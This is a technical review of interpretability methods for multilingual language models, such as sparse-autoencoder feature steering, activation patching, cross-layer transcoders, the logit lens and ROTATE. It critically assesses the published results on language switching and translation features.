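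Amplifying a feature tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablating it tests whether the model depends on it. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of features sufficient if activating it improves the result, necessary if suppressing it makes the result worse, and specific if matched random features don't have the same effect. These findings hold only for the model and kind of edit tested. Ablating a feature that the model uses can also have little effect if another feature carries the same information, as seems to happen with Deng and colleagues' pairs of French features.

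### The procedure

1. Pick candidates on parallel text by comparing each feature's activity on translations of the same sentences. Keep other sentences for testing. For a language without translations, *LangFIR* (2026) proposes a way to find features from text in that language alone.
2. Change the feature's strength from z to z′ and add only the difference to the residual stream, h′ = h + (z′ − z)·d, where d is the feature's direction. This keeps the SAE's reconstruction error in place.
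3. Measure the language of the output with a classifier, then its quality, then both again in other languages, especially related ones.
4. Repeat the test with random features of equal strength.

The last step matters because a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) takes its random features from the same SAE and accepts only those whose average strength, when active, is within a factor of two of the tested feature's. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of negation, rescales the edit instead. To compare directions a and b, it sets

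α_b = α_a × ‖a‖ / ‖b‖

so that both edits have the same length. If a has length 20 and a strength of 2, a direction of length 5 needs a strength of 8.

The comparison needs several random features, because switching off just one may happen to do no harm. Even with twenty, a feature no different from them would have the largest effect about one time in 21. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) also checks that the effect is specific. It switches off features that seem to signal grammatical errors and requires that well-formed sentences stay almost unaffected. Likewise, switching off a Thai feature should have little effect on how the model handles English or Lao.

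### Switching the output language with one feature

In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to change a model's output language by editing a single feature. They used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with the released Gemma Scope SAEs. For each of four languages, they ran 1,000 English sentences and their translations through the model and subtracted each feature's average strength in English from its average in the other language. At every layer, they kept the three features with the largest differences. Features chosen using averages at the last token of each sentence were better than those chosen using averages over all tokens.

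They then gave the model 500 unfinished English sentences, such as "Artificial intelligence is important because", and added the measured difference to one feature while the model wrote each continuation. For comparison, they asked the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to write in the target language. They scored meaning by the similarity between the English prompt and the output, using LaBSE, a model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors across languages. An output in the wrong language scored zero, so the last two rows show the average divided by the success rate, which is a rough similarity for the successful outputs alone.

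| Gemma-2-9B | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the target language, steered | 97.8% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 85.2% |
| In the target language, prompted | 35.6% | 59.8% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Similarity, steered | 0.509 | 0.435 | 0.458 | 0.395 |
| Similarity, prompted | 0.277 | 0.444 | 0.595 | 0.477 |
| Similarity of successful outputs, steered | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
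| Similarity of successful outputs, prompted | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Changing one feature is clearly enough to change the output language. Chou and colleagues report the best of three features per layer, which across 42 layers gives 126 candidates per language. Selecting the best may have raised the success rates by a few points, but not from near zero to 85%. They don't report a test with random features of equal strength, but this matters less than usual because a random feature is unlikely to produce Chinese in one case and French in another. The success rates from prompting look low for a chat model, and a more explicit instruction would probably raise them.

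It is less clear whether steering preserves the meaning. Chou and colleagues note that two English continuations of the same prompt have a similarity of only 0.456, about the same as the steered scores. But that figure compares two outputs, while the steered scores compare an output with its prompt. Among successful outputs, those produced by prompting are much closer to the prompt than the steered ones, perhaps partly because a chat model tends to repeat or translate what it was given. In one published example, the steered continuation is in fluent Spanish and on topic but makes little sense. It says that artificial intelligence is important because it is the intelligence that human beings have.

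Steering had almost no effect in early layers. It preserved meaning best at layers 29 to 36 for Spanish and French. Results for Chinese and Japanese were also good at similar depths but varied more. Similarity rose sharply at layers 23 and 29, where a single attention head contributed far more to the language features than any other. At layer 30, which also steered well, most of the signal came from layer 29. These contributions are correlations, and Chou and colleagues did not test them by switching the heads off.

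The success rates also depend on the task being easy, since an unfinished sentence contains no request for a particular language. Success rates were much lower in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, where the intervention had to overcome a prompt in a competing language. The experiments took up to 14 hours per language on one A100.

### Steering to get better answers

Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, used similar edits, but to make a model more accurate in the language of its prompt. For each language, they scored features much as Deng and colleagues did, using 500 FLORES-200 sentences, and kept the three with the largest differences in either direction. They combined these into one vector and added it to the residual stream after the final layer, at the last token of the prompt. They used separate validation questions to choose the vector's strength for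 each language.

In XCOPA, the task is to choose which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. In PAWS-X, it is to classify whether two sentences mean the same thing. XNLI is the three-way inference test from the neuron experiments.

| Test and model | Languages | Guessing | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA, Gemma-3-12B | 9 | 50% | 54.5% | 65.8% | 11.3 |
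| XNLI, Gemma-3-12B | 9 | 33% | 45.6% | 49.8% | 4.1 |
| PAWS-X, Gemma-3-12B | 5 | 50% | 54.8% | 62.6% | 7.8 |
| XCOPA, Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 50% | 58.8% | 62.2% | 3.3 |

Gemma's average gains are larger than chance would explain, but results for individual languages vary a lot. On XCOPA, Italian gained 17.5 points and Estonian 1.5. German lost 2.5 points on XNLI and gained 12.9 on PAWS-X. Over a third of Qwen's total gain came from Chinese.

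There is a much simpler explanation for these gains than better understanding of the language. The model answers with a letter, and the edit comes after the last layer, so the new vector can affect the answer only through the output matrix. Let w_A and w_B be the rows of that matrix for the letters A and B, with the fixed weights of the final normalisation folded in. The model picks A if

(w_A − w_B)·h + α(w_A − w_B)·v > 0

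where v is the steering vector. The second term is the same for every question in a language. On a two-option test, the edit can therefore only move the boundary between A and B by a fixed amount.

Shifting every score difference by the same amount can greatly improve a model's accuracy. Suppose A is the right answer to half the questions and B to the other half. The model's score for A exceeds its score for B by 2 when A is right and by 0.5 when B is right, so it always answers A and gets half the questions right. Subtracting 1 from every difference makes all its answers correct, although the subtraction adds no information about which answer is right.

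The other results fit this explanation. Before steering, the same Gemma model solved 80.5% of the problems on MGSM, a multilingual test of school mathematics, so a score of 54.5% on a two-way choice suggests trouble with the answer format. Wang and Koehn also gave this chat model the prompts without its usual chat formatting. On MGSM, where the model writes out its solution, steering added only 0.6 points. Adding the vector at layer 6, where later layers could have used it in more complicated ways, worked about as well on the XCOPA validation questions as adding it at the end.

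Wang and Koehn compared editing their features with other edits. Rescaling the whole state had no effect, and couldn't have had one, because it multiplies both letters' scores equally. Editing three raw dimensions of the state gave smaller gains than editing three features. Projecting the whole state towards English did better than editing the features on XCOPA and PAWS-X (where it scored 67.5%) but worse on XNLI. Wang and Koehn didn't test random features of equal strength or a constant added directly to one letter's score. Without those comparisons, the gains are weak evidence that strengthening language features improves reasoning. The gains also don't show any effect on the output language, since every answer was a letter.

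They also found that converting the Chinese questions to pinyin reduced the three Chinese features to between 0.3% and 42% of their usual strength. This agrees with Verma and colleagues' romanisation results, though pinyin changes the tokens as well as the script.

### Twenty-two candidates and one clear cause

In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feature that recurs in several language settings has the same effect in all of them. They repeated the search in *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), which had looked for features that make a model start translating but had mostly used English prompts and source text.

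The search first looks for features that are often and strongly active at three points in a translation prompt, such as just before the source text. At each point, it keeps only the 50 strongest features among those that fire in more than 60% of cases with an average strength above 10. It then switches off each of these features in turn and records how the model's internal state changes at the last token. It keeps a feature if at least 95% of the variation in these changes lies along one direction, which means that removing the feature has much the same effect every time.

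Nguyen and colleagues ran this search on Gemma 2 2B in four settings:

- English to Chinese with an English prompt
- Chinese to English with a Chinese prompt
- Chinese to Japanese with a Chinese prompt
- Chinese to Japanese with an English prompt

Between 42 and 83 features passed in each setting, and 22 passed in all four. In Gemma 3 4B, by coincidence, 22 also passed in all four. They then doubled each feature, or set it to zero, at the last token of the prompt on 862 new examples. A feature that starts translation should raise the COMET score when doubled and lower it when removed. The table shows the range over the four settings for some of the 44 features:

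| Model, layer and feature | Change when doubled | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, 5717 | +2.33 to +5.22 | −5.85 to −0.49 |
| Gemma 2, layer 8, 2024 | −0.62 to −0.08 | +0.28 to +0.63 |
| Gemma 2, layer 24, 8119 | −1.13 to +1.80 | −3.07 to +0.84 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, 348 | −19.72 to −1.96 | −12.07 to +2.96 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, 2456 | +0.59 to +2.23 | −4.15 to −3.29 |
| Gemma 3, layer 18, 11066 | +0.58 to +0.95 | −1.95 to −0.46 |
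| Gemma 3, layer 12, 273 | −6.41 to −1.39 | −19.72 to −10.49 |

In Gemma 2, only feature 5717 had the expected effect in all four settings. Eleven of the other 21 never changed the score by as much as a point. Some features had the opposite effect, such as feature 2024, which slightly hurt translation when doubled and slightly helped when removed. Feature 8119 behaved as expected for translation into Chinese and Japanese but not into English. Feature 348 had large effects, but doubling it always hurt translation and removing it usually did too. The model may need this feature at about its normal strength for something more general than translation.

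The result for Gemma 3 is less clear-cut than the paper suggests. Feature 2456 has the largest consistent effect, but six of the other 21 features also have effects with the expected sign in all eight tests. Their effects are mostly under a point, though in one setting doubling feature 11066 helped slightly more than doubling 2456. These features may contribute jointly to translation, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test any of them in combination. Feature 273 shows why researchers should test both removing and doubling a feature. Removing it lowers scores by 10 to 20 points, which on its own would make it look like the most important translation feature in the model, but doubling it also lowers scores.

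The two main features kept their effects in a wider test of 23 settings with six languages. In all 23, doubling feature 5717 improved translation by 1.0 to 7.5 points, and removing it made translation worse. In Gemma 3, doubling feature 2456 improved translation in 19 settings and removing it worsened translation in 22, counting only statistically significant changes. Gemma 3 already translated much better, so it had less to gain. The best strength was about two to three times normal, and beyond that the benefit levelled off or reversed.

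Feature 5717 seems to affect whether the model translates at all more than how well it translates. For English to Chinese, 35.6% of Gemma 2's outputs were not translations before the intervention, mostly because the model did something else with the text. Doubling the feature cut that share to 21.9%, and removing the feature raised it to 52.9%. In one example, the model without the feature summarised a news story in English instead of translating it. Nguyen and colleagues also found almost no effect on summarising or on picking out names. But Gemma 2 already scored close to zero on much of that test, so its score could hardly have fallen.

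### Separating the choice of language from the content

Activation patching, which Qian and Scherrer used on translations, copies whole internal states from one run to another, so it doesn't require choosing any features. But a copied state may carry both the content and the choice of language. Suppose a model translates a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. If copying a state from the first run into the second produces a good English sentence, the state may have supplied the meaning, or it may only have made the model more likely to write in English.

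To separate the output language from the meaning, they also copied states from other sentences, because a state from an unrelated sentence can carry "write English" but not the right meaning. They copied only the state of the last prompt token, one layer at a time. They also tried copying in the average state over many good runs, and adding the average difference between good and bad runs.

All four methods produced the switch to English at layers 15 and 16 of Gemma-3-4B. A state from an unrelated sentence worked as well as one from the matching sentence, so the push towards English contains no information about the sentence. The source began to matter at layer 17. On four-option reading questions that the model had answered wrongly in one language and correctly in another, copying the state from the matching question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying a state from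 an unrelated question at layer 17 gave 26%, about what guessing would give.

The same order appeared in two other models:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Push towards English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| How closely the SAE rebuilds the state | 90–96% | 45–73% | 26–55% |

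In Llama, the push towards English builds up over several layers, so the first two stages are harder to tell apart. The patching evidence for the last stage comes from few successful switches. Patching changed the output to the other language in at most 12% of cases for Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish and 8% for Ukrainian and Russian, compared with over 40% for Khmer and Chinese. But vocabulary projection in Gemma independently supports this stage. When the model translates into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stays at 5–10% up to layer 23, then rises to 38% at layer 24 and 97% by the end.

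Editing SAE features did not reproduce the switch to English. Qian and Scherrer checked three to seven language features per layer by hand, then added the ones for English, removed the ones for the other language, or did both. Only 0–5% of the output was in English, compared with 76–97% after copying or adding a full state. At the layers where the switch happens, the best combination of 50 features captures only about half of the direction that causes it. For related languages, the features capture over 90% of the direction, but editing them at the last token didn't change the language either.

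This doesn't contradict Chou and colleagues' success with single features, because Qian and Scherrer changed one token's state only once, before the first generated word, and their prompt named the target language and gave five examples. But the failure means that researchers can't conclude a model has no direction for a language switch just because they find no feature behind it. In Llama, the SAE reconstructed the state so poorly that Qian and Scherrer didn't attempt the test.

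The patching results don't depend on an SAE, but producing them was expensive. A typical pair of translation directions took 25 GPU-hours in Gemma and 207 in Llama. All the interventions together took about 16,500 GPU-hours, or roughly $50,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

### Following features across layers

Patching locates a change at a layer but doesn't identify the features that produce it. Separate SAEs don't link features between layers, and one concept may appear as a new feature in each. A cross-layer transcoder, introduced by Anthropic researchers in 2025, lets a feature at one layer contribute to the output of every later feed-forward network. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, write it as

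z_ℓ = ReLU(E_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

m̂_k = Σ D_{ℓ→k} z_ℓ + c_k, summed over the layers ℓ up to and including k

Here h_ℓ is the input to the feed-forward network at layer ℓ, z_ℓ is the list of feature strengths at that layer, and m̂_k is the reconstruction of the network's output at layer k. Each matrix D_{ℓ→k} holds the directions that features from layer ℓ add to the reconstruction at layer k. In a three-layer model, layer 1 features help reconstruct the outputs of all three layers, while layer 3 features help reconstruct only the output of layer 3.

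Researchers use a simplified copy of the model to calculate how much one feature contributes to another. They hold attention and normalisation fixed at their values for one prompt, which makes the path between two features linear. They then draw the strongest links as an attribution graph, which runs from the input tokens through the features to the predicted word.

Harrasse and colleagues trained small models with 12 layers and 178 million weights on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, depending on the model, with the rest split equally among the other four languages. They also trained one model without English. They computed the entropy of each feature's activity across the languages, as LAPE does for neurons, and averaged it by layer.

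In every mixture, features in the early and late layers were more tied to one language, and features in the middle layers fired across languages. The model trained without English had the same pattern, and sharing peaked at layers 5 and 6, so English text isn't necessary for features to be shared across languages. A four-layer model did not show the pattern, so some depth may be necessary. These scores only measure when a feature fires, but a feature active in all five languages could still promote English words, which would fit the push towards English that Qian and Scherrer found.

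The attribution graphs add evidence about output. A few late-layer features fired on 50–100% of the tokens in one language. Replacing one language's features with another's moved the right word in the new language much higher in the model's ranking, but making it the top prediction usually required further edits or a search over intervention strengths. The graphs also link errors in Arabic to words split into several tokens, which the first layers have to reassemble. In the model trained on 90% English data, a group of features linking men and women was missing from the Arabic graph for "The opposite of 'men' is", and adding it produced the right answer. But the researchers grouped the features by hand and tried many strengths, so random groups of equal strength would have been a useful comparison.

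One of their results can't be right as stated. They report that 77–89% of the features specific to one language are also specific to another, but they call a feature specific to a language only if at least half of the text sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could meet this condition for two languages only if exactly half of those sequences were in each.

Cross-layer transcoders are large because each pair of layers needs its own matrix. A model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 of them, or 78 for 12 layers. With 24,576 features per layer, these matrices hold about 1.5 billion weights, eight times as many as the model they describe. Harrasse and colleagues report that their models and transcoders required thousands of GPU-hours.

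*CLT-Forge*, an open-source library by Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), makes training cheaper by splitting the features between processors and compressing the stored activations. Compression cut the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4, but introduced a 12.5% error in the stored values. The researchers used the library to train a transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features at each of 16 layers, on 300 million tokens. This took 17 hours on eight H100s, which is 136 H100-hours, or about $400 at $3 an hour. The training text came from OpenWebText, a mostly English collection, so a multilingual version would need a separate training run. Split equally between 21 languages, 300 million tokens would give each only 14 million. Even good transcoders leave 20–30% of the variance unexplained, so part of what a model does for any language is missing from the graph.

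### Signs that an intervention has gone wrong

Measuring only how often the model writes in the intended language can miss all of the problems in the table below. Repetition is easy to miss because it takes two forms. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports that in one setting, a standard check flagged 30.6% of outputs, mostly for looping words, although their vocabulary was almost as varied as usual. In another setting, the check flagged nothing, but the model kept reusing the same phrases and the variety of its vocabulary fell to 35% of the usual level.

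Damage to related languages has been tested least. Neither Chou and colleagues nor Wang and Koehn measured whether steering a model towards one language harms its performance in related languages, even though switching off French neurons had badly damaged a model's Spanish in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

| Sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent output in the wrong language | The edit pushed the model towards a default language, often English, or stopped it from doing the task | Classify the language of every output before averaging quality scores, and read some of the failures |
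| Repeated words or phrases | The edit is too strong | Lower the strength, and compare both word loops and variety of vocabulary with unedited output |
| Damage to related languages | The languages share the feature, or its direction overlaps with one they use | Test the closest relatives and an unrelated language, and compare with random features of equal strength |
| An effect at one layer only | A lucky result among many layers, or a real but narrow transition | Repeat on new prompts and at the neighbouring layers |
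| Harm from both doubling and removing | The model needs the feature at its normal strength for something more general | Test other tasks before naming the feature after this one |
| Better scores on multiple-choice tests only | The edit favours one answer letter | Swap the order of the options, and try adding a constant to one letter's score |

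## Reading neurons and activations without a sparse autoencoder

Qian and Scherrer made a model switch to English with a single vector, the difference between two averages, but could not do so by editing SAE features. Several other methods also work directly on a model's weights and activations without an SAE, and most take far less compute than training one.

### Vocabulary projection

Vocabulary projection applies the output matrix U, which a model normally uses only after its last layer, at an earlier point. For a state h at any layer,

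p = softmax(U·N(h))

where N is the model's final normalisation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Researchers call this the logit lens. Multiplying U by a neuron's output vector shows which tokens the neuron promotes. That needs no text, and for all 458,000 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B it takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on 30,000 tokens.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama-2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English. They wrote prompts with one obvious next word. One prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then *fleur* ("flower"), so the next token should be 花. They recorded the probabilities of 花 and "flower" at every layer. In the largest, 80-layer model, neither word had any noticeable probability up to layer 40. The English word was then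 more probable until layer 70, and the Chinese word was more probable in the last ten layers. The same order appeared in the smaller models and in a fill-in-the-blank task.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers work with abstract concepts, which lie closer to English words than to others because so much of the training data was English. They stop short of concluding that the model translates into English and then out again, although the results look that way. They also measured how closely each state lines up with the vocabulary's token vectors, relative to how closely those vectors line up with each other. The figure stayed near 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so much of a middle-layer state points in directions that the projection can't pick up.

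Later evidence mostly supports an English bias without a translation step. In Gemma-3-4B, projection also shows the push towards English that Qian and Scherrer found by patching. The push appears one layer before the content of the sentence, whereas if the model were translating a finished English sentence, the content should appear no later than the language. The bias also depends on training. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, found that Qwen3 turned to English tokens at an earlier layer than two other reasoning models, Swallow and CAT-Thinking, did. In the last few layers, Swallow moved towards English and CAT-Thinking moved away from it.

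*Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) reports evidence against the idea that models generally process other languages through English. Llama-3.1-8B had to answer questions using documents in several languages and cite its source with a single digit. Correct and incorrect digits both appeared around layers 18 to 20, with the correct ones slightly ahead. The digit of an English document did not lead at first and then fall behind, as it might have if the model preferred English internally. But digits aren't specific to any language, so this test can only detect a preference for English documents, and the middle layers could still favour English words.

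A projection also shows only what a state would predict if the model stopped there. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens. Training doesn't prepare middle-layer states to be read directly through the output matrix, so early readings are especially unreliable. Gurgurov and colleagues used only the last ten layers for this reason. A "tuned lens" adds a trained correction at each layer, but Wendler and colleagues avoided it because it learns to predict the final output and would hide any intermediate English stage.

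### Words that take several tokens

The logit lens scores single tokens, and many tokens occur in more than one language. The token "an", for example, is common in English, French and German. *LinguaMap* (2026) therefore joins tokens into whole words before it identifies the language.

When a projection ranks a single byte first, a researcher may not be able to identify the word or even the language. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes, every Hindi letter starts with the same byte as every Thai, Tamil and Bengali letter. If a tokenizer splits a Hindi word into bytes, its first token could therefore begin almost any word in any of these four languages.

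This also biases the evidence towards English, which usually has a whole-word token for a common concept. In Wendler and colleagues' tests, all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. When the model only had to repeat a French, German or Russian word, the probability of the English word rose first. When it repeated a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose with that of the English word or before it. The tokenizer therefore probably explains part of the English stage, but it can't explain all of it, because English also came first when the model translated into single-token Chinese words.

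Concept Lens, from Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, reads out whole phrases. It starts from an existing single-token readout, such as the J-lens, which first multiplies the state by

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The J-lens matrix estimates how a small change at a given layer would change the final states, so it converts a middle state into a form that the output matrix can convert into token scores. In one example, the prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens has the model complete tokens like this one into candidate phrases, including "black hole". It then places each candidate in a fixed prompt, followed by a neutral sentence about Paris, subtracts the usual values from the model's states over that sentence, and averages the results. It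 ranks the candidates by how closely the resulting direction matches the original state.

Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 prompts that each hinted at an unnamed concept, in five models with 8 to 70 billion weights. The right phrase ranked in the top ten at some middle layer in 36.6% of cases with the J-lens and 54.5% with a variant called the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for an older method that uses a fixed list of concepts. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the figure rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, so most failures come from the search for candidates rather than the scoring.

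They also split 500 single-token words in two, such as *airport* into *air* and *port*, and checked which original word the derived direction matched. It matched the correct word in at least 98% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% for directions built from the fragments alone. This is encouraging for languages whose words are split into several tokens, although *air* and *port* are meaningful pieces, unlike the bytes of a Burmese letter. The search would also work less well for such scripts because it needs a first token that narrows down the phrase. Natural language autoencoders, which write whole sentences about an activation, avoid this restriction but need training.

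### ROTATE

Projecting a polysemantic neuron's weights into vocabulary space can produce a jumble of tokens, because several lists overlap. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that tries to separate these lists using only the model's weights.

ROTATE's signal is kurtosis, which CRANE computed over a neuron's relevance to different texts. ROTATE computes it over the token scores from projecting a weight vector, then subtracts 3 so that the result, K, is zero for a normal distribution. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a vector that gives ten tokens a score of 1 and the rest 0 has a K of 95, while one that gives half the tokens a score of 1 and the rest 0 has a K of −2. High kurtosis therefore means that a vector strongly affects a few tokens and has little effect on the rest. Avrahamy and colleagues checked the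 signal on neurons that earlier work had tied to a single concept. In Llama-2-7B, the median neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers.

For a weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a vector v that has higher kurtosis but still points in a similar direction. It obtains v by reflection:

v = w·R, with R = I − 2hhᵀ / ‖h‖²

where I is the identity matrix and h is a vector that starts out random. The reflection changes the direction of w but not its length, and the method has to learn only h, which has as many entries as w. In two dimensions, h = (1, −1) turns (3, 1) into (1, 3). Gradient descent then adjusts h to minimise

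loss = −λ ln(1 + K) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first part rewards high kurtosis, and the second penalises any difference in direction between v and w. In the example the cosine is 0.6, so the penalty is 0.4. The constant λ sets the balance between the two parts. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting v a vocabulary channel.

Repeating this from new random starts mostly finds the same channel, so after each round ROTATE masks the tokens whose scores are furthest from the mean, which excludes them from the kurtosis. It runs 50 rounds for each weight vector. From the start it also masks "glitch tokens", barely trained vocabulary entries whose extreme values would otherwise pull the search towards them. In a test with 20 rounds, the channels accounted for 78% of the vector's length with masking and 19% without it.

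The main tests used 100 random neurons from each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Finding the channels required no text, but a language model described each one using its top 50 tokens and excerpts from the Pile, a mostly English text collection. A channel counted as faithful if texts that fit its description activated the neuron significantly more than texts that didn't. To measure completeness, a judge model read a text that activated the neuron and picked the matching channel description out of five.

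| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, SAE with Neuronpedia labels | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness, SAE with new labels | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, SAE with Neuronpedia labels | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
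| Completeness, SAE with new labels | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Completeness, random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE outperforms the SAEs throughout the table, but the SAEs weren't trained to decompose neurons. Their features came from the residual stream, and the comparison used the 15 that best matched each neuron's weights, against 50 channels for ROTATE. The table shows that ROTATE is better at decomposing neurons, but it doesn't compare the two methods for reading activations.

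Two further results are weaker than they look. Removing a channel from a neuron's weights nearly silenced the neuron on that channel's inputs and hardly changed it on others. However, the researchers had assigned each input x to the channel with the largest x·v, and removing a channel lowers the neuron's gate input by (w·v)(x·v), so the assignment favours this outcome. They also report that a channel's top tokens have a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in the neuron's plain projection, and take this as a sign that ROTATE finds tokens that projection misses. But tokens unrelated to the neuron would have a similar median rank, about 128,000. A channel's token list is therefore weak evidence about the neuron until a test on activations supports it.

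For each of 150 Llama neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues merged ROTATE's channel descriptions into one description for positive activations and one for negative activations. A judge model preferred these to existing kinds of description, including Transluce's, two to three times as often as it preferred the existing ones. The lead over Transluce's descriptions was largest on moderate activations. On the strongest activations in the Pile, ROTATE's descriptions roughly tied with descriptions written from both example texts and promoted tokens.

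None of the main experiments compares languages, though one example suggests the method could find concepts shared across them. Neuron 9005 at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B activates positively on technical text about negation and polarity. It activates negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", where it promotes "until" along with the Spanish *hasta* and part of the French *jusqu'à*. But kurtosis depends on the tokenizer, just as plain projection does. A concept that takes one English token produces a sharp peak, while the same concept in Burmese is spread over fragments that many other words share, so ROTATE may well find channels for Burmese script but miss those for Burmese words.

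ROTATE's running time is uncertain. Avrahamy and colleagues report 6.7 hours on one H100 for the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. All 32 layers would then take about 214 hours, or $640 at $3 an hour. But they also report 11 minutes per round for 5,000 neurons. At that speed, one layer would take 26 hours and the whole model about 840, or $2,500. Labeling would cost more than running ROTATE in either case, because 50 channels per neuron make 23 million descriptions, or about $25,000 with EleutherAI's token counts and prices of $1 and $5 per million tokens. It makes more sense to run ROTATE on a few thousand neurons that a language test has already selected.

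### Reading an SAE feature from its weights

Anyone who already has an SAE can use similar projections to interpret its features without collecting example texts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compute two lists of token scores for each feature:

input scores = W·e

output scores = U·N(d)

where W is the table of token vectors at the model's input, e the direction the SAE's encoder reads and d the direction the decoder writes. The input scores show which tokens tend to switch the feature on, and the output scores show which tokens it promotes.

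Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten top tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores concentrate on few tokens. Judged by output scores, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B meet this definition, mostly in the early and late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none do in the first layers and over half do in the last. Llama's input scores show the opposite trend, so looking only at promoted tokens would miss most of what its early features do. Gemma's input and output token lists largely agree because it uses the same matrix for both.

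To test the method, they switched off 100 semantic features per layer and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. In 88–100% of pairs, the change was larger than for a non-semantic feature of equal size. Features without a clear token list may still affect attention. Liu and Deng multiply d by the next layer's attention matrices to see whether a feature affects which earlier tokens a token attends to, or how strongly later tokens attend to that token.

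The spelling test is poorly suited to multilingual models. One Gemma feature promotes "your" and its equivalents in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean, and it passes because most of its top tokens are variants of the English word. A feature that promoted the word once in each of ten scripts would interest a multilingual researcher more, but would probably fail. Comparing only the tokens' vectors would avoid this problem.

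### Averages and probes

A researcher who knows what to look for can compare averages instead. The difference of means for two languages is the model's average state on text in one minus its average state on text in the other. Computing it takes one pass over the text and a subtraction, and parallel sentences are again the safest material. Qian and Scherrer computed theirs from prompts for translation into English and into another language. Across 980 cases, adding it at layer 16 of Gemma-3-4B raised the output's match with the English reference by 29.4 points on chrF++, a score based on shared characters and words. Copying in the whole state from the matching English run raised it by 28.5 points.

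AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, found that simple methods did better than SAEs at both, with the difference of means among the best for detection. These methods require someone to choose the concept beforehand, whereas an SAE can reveal features nobody thought of. This limitation hardly matters for language identity, since researchers already have the list of languages.

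A single probe can distinguish many languages. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, averaged the states of Llama 3.2 1B over each sentence and trained a linear classifier at each of the model's 16 layers. They used 5,000 sentences for each of about 200 language varieties. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88 at any layer. Thai scored at least 0.99 at every layer, but Hindi scored only 0.74 to 0.77 because the classifier confused it with other languages written in Devanagari. A classifier for 201 varieties has about 412,000 weights, compared with 134 million for an SAE of width 32,768 at the same layer.

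Parallel sentences gave similar results. Martins and Dunn took 400,000 sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French from the European Parliament and averaged the states for each language. At layers 1, 8 and 16, the states of at least 98% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language.

They conclude that language-specific information is present throughout the model and that language identity remains the main organising factor even in the middle layers. The results support the first claim better than the second. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so traces of the original token vectors can survive to the end unless the model removes them. A classifier given an average of those traces can recognise a language by its words, much as it could from word counts. The language can therefore be easy to recover at layer 8 even if the model's computation there uses mostly shared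 features. A probe on the token vectors before the first layer would show how much the layers add.

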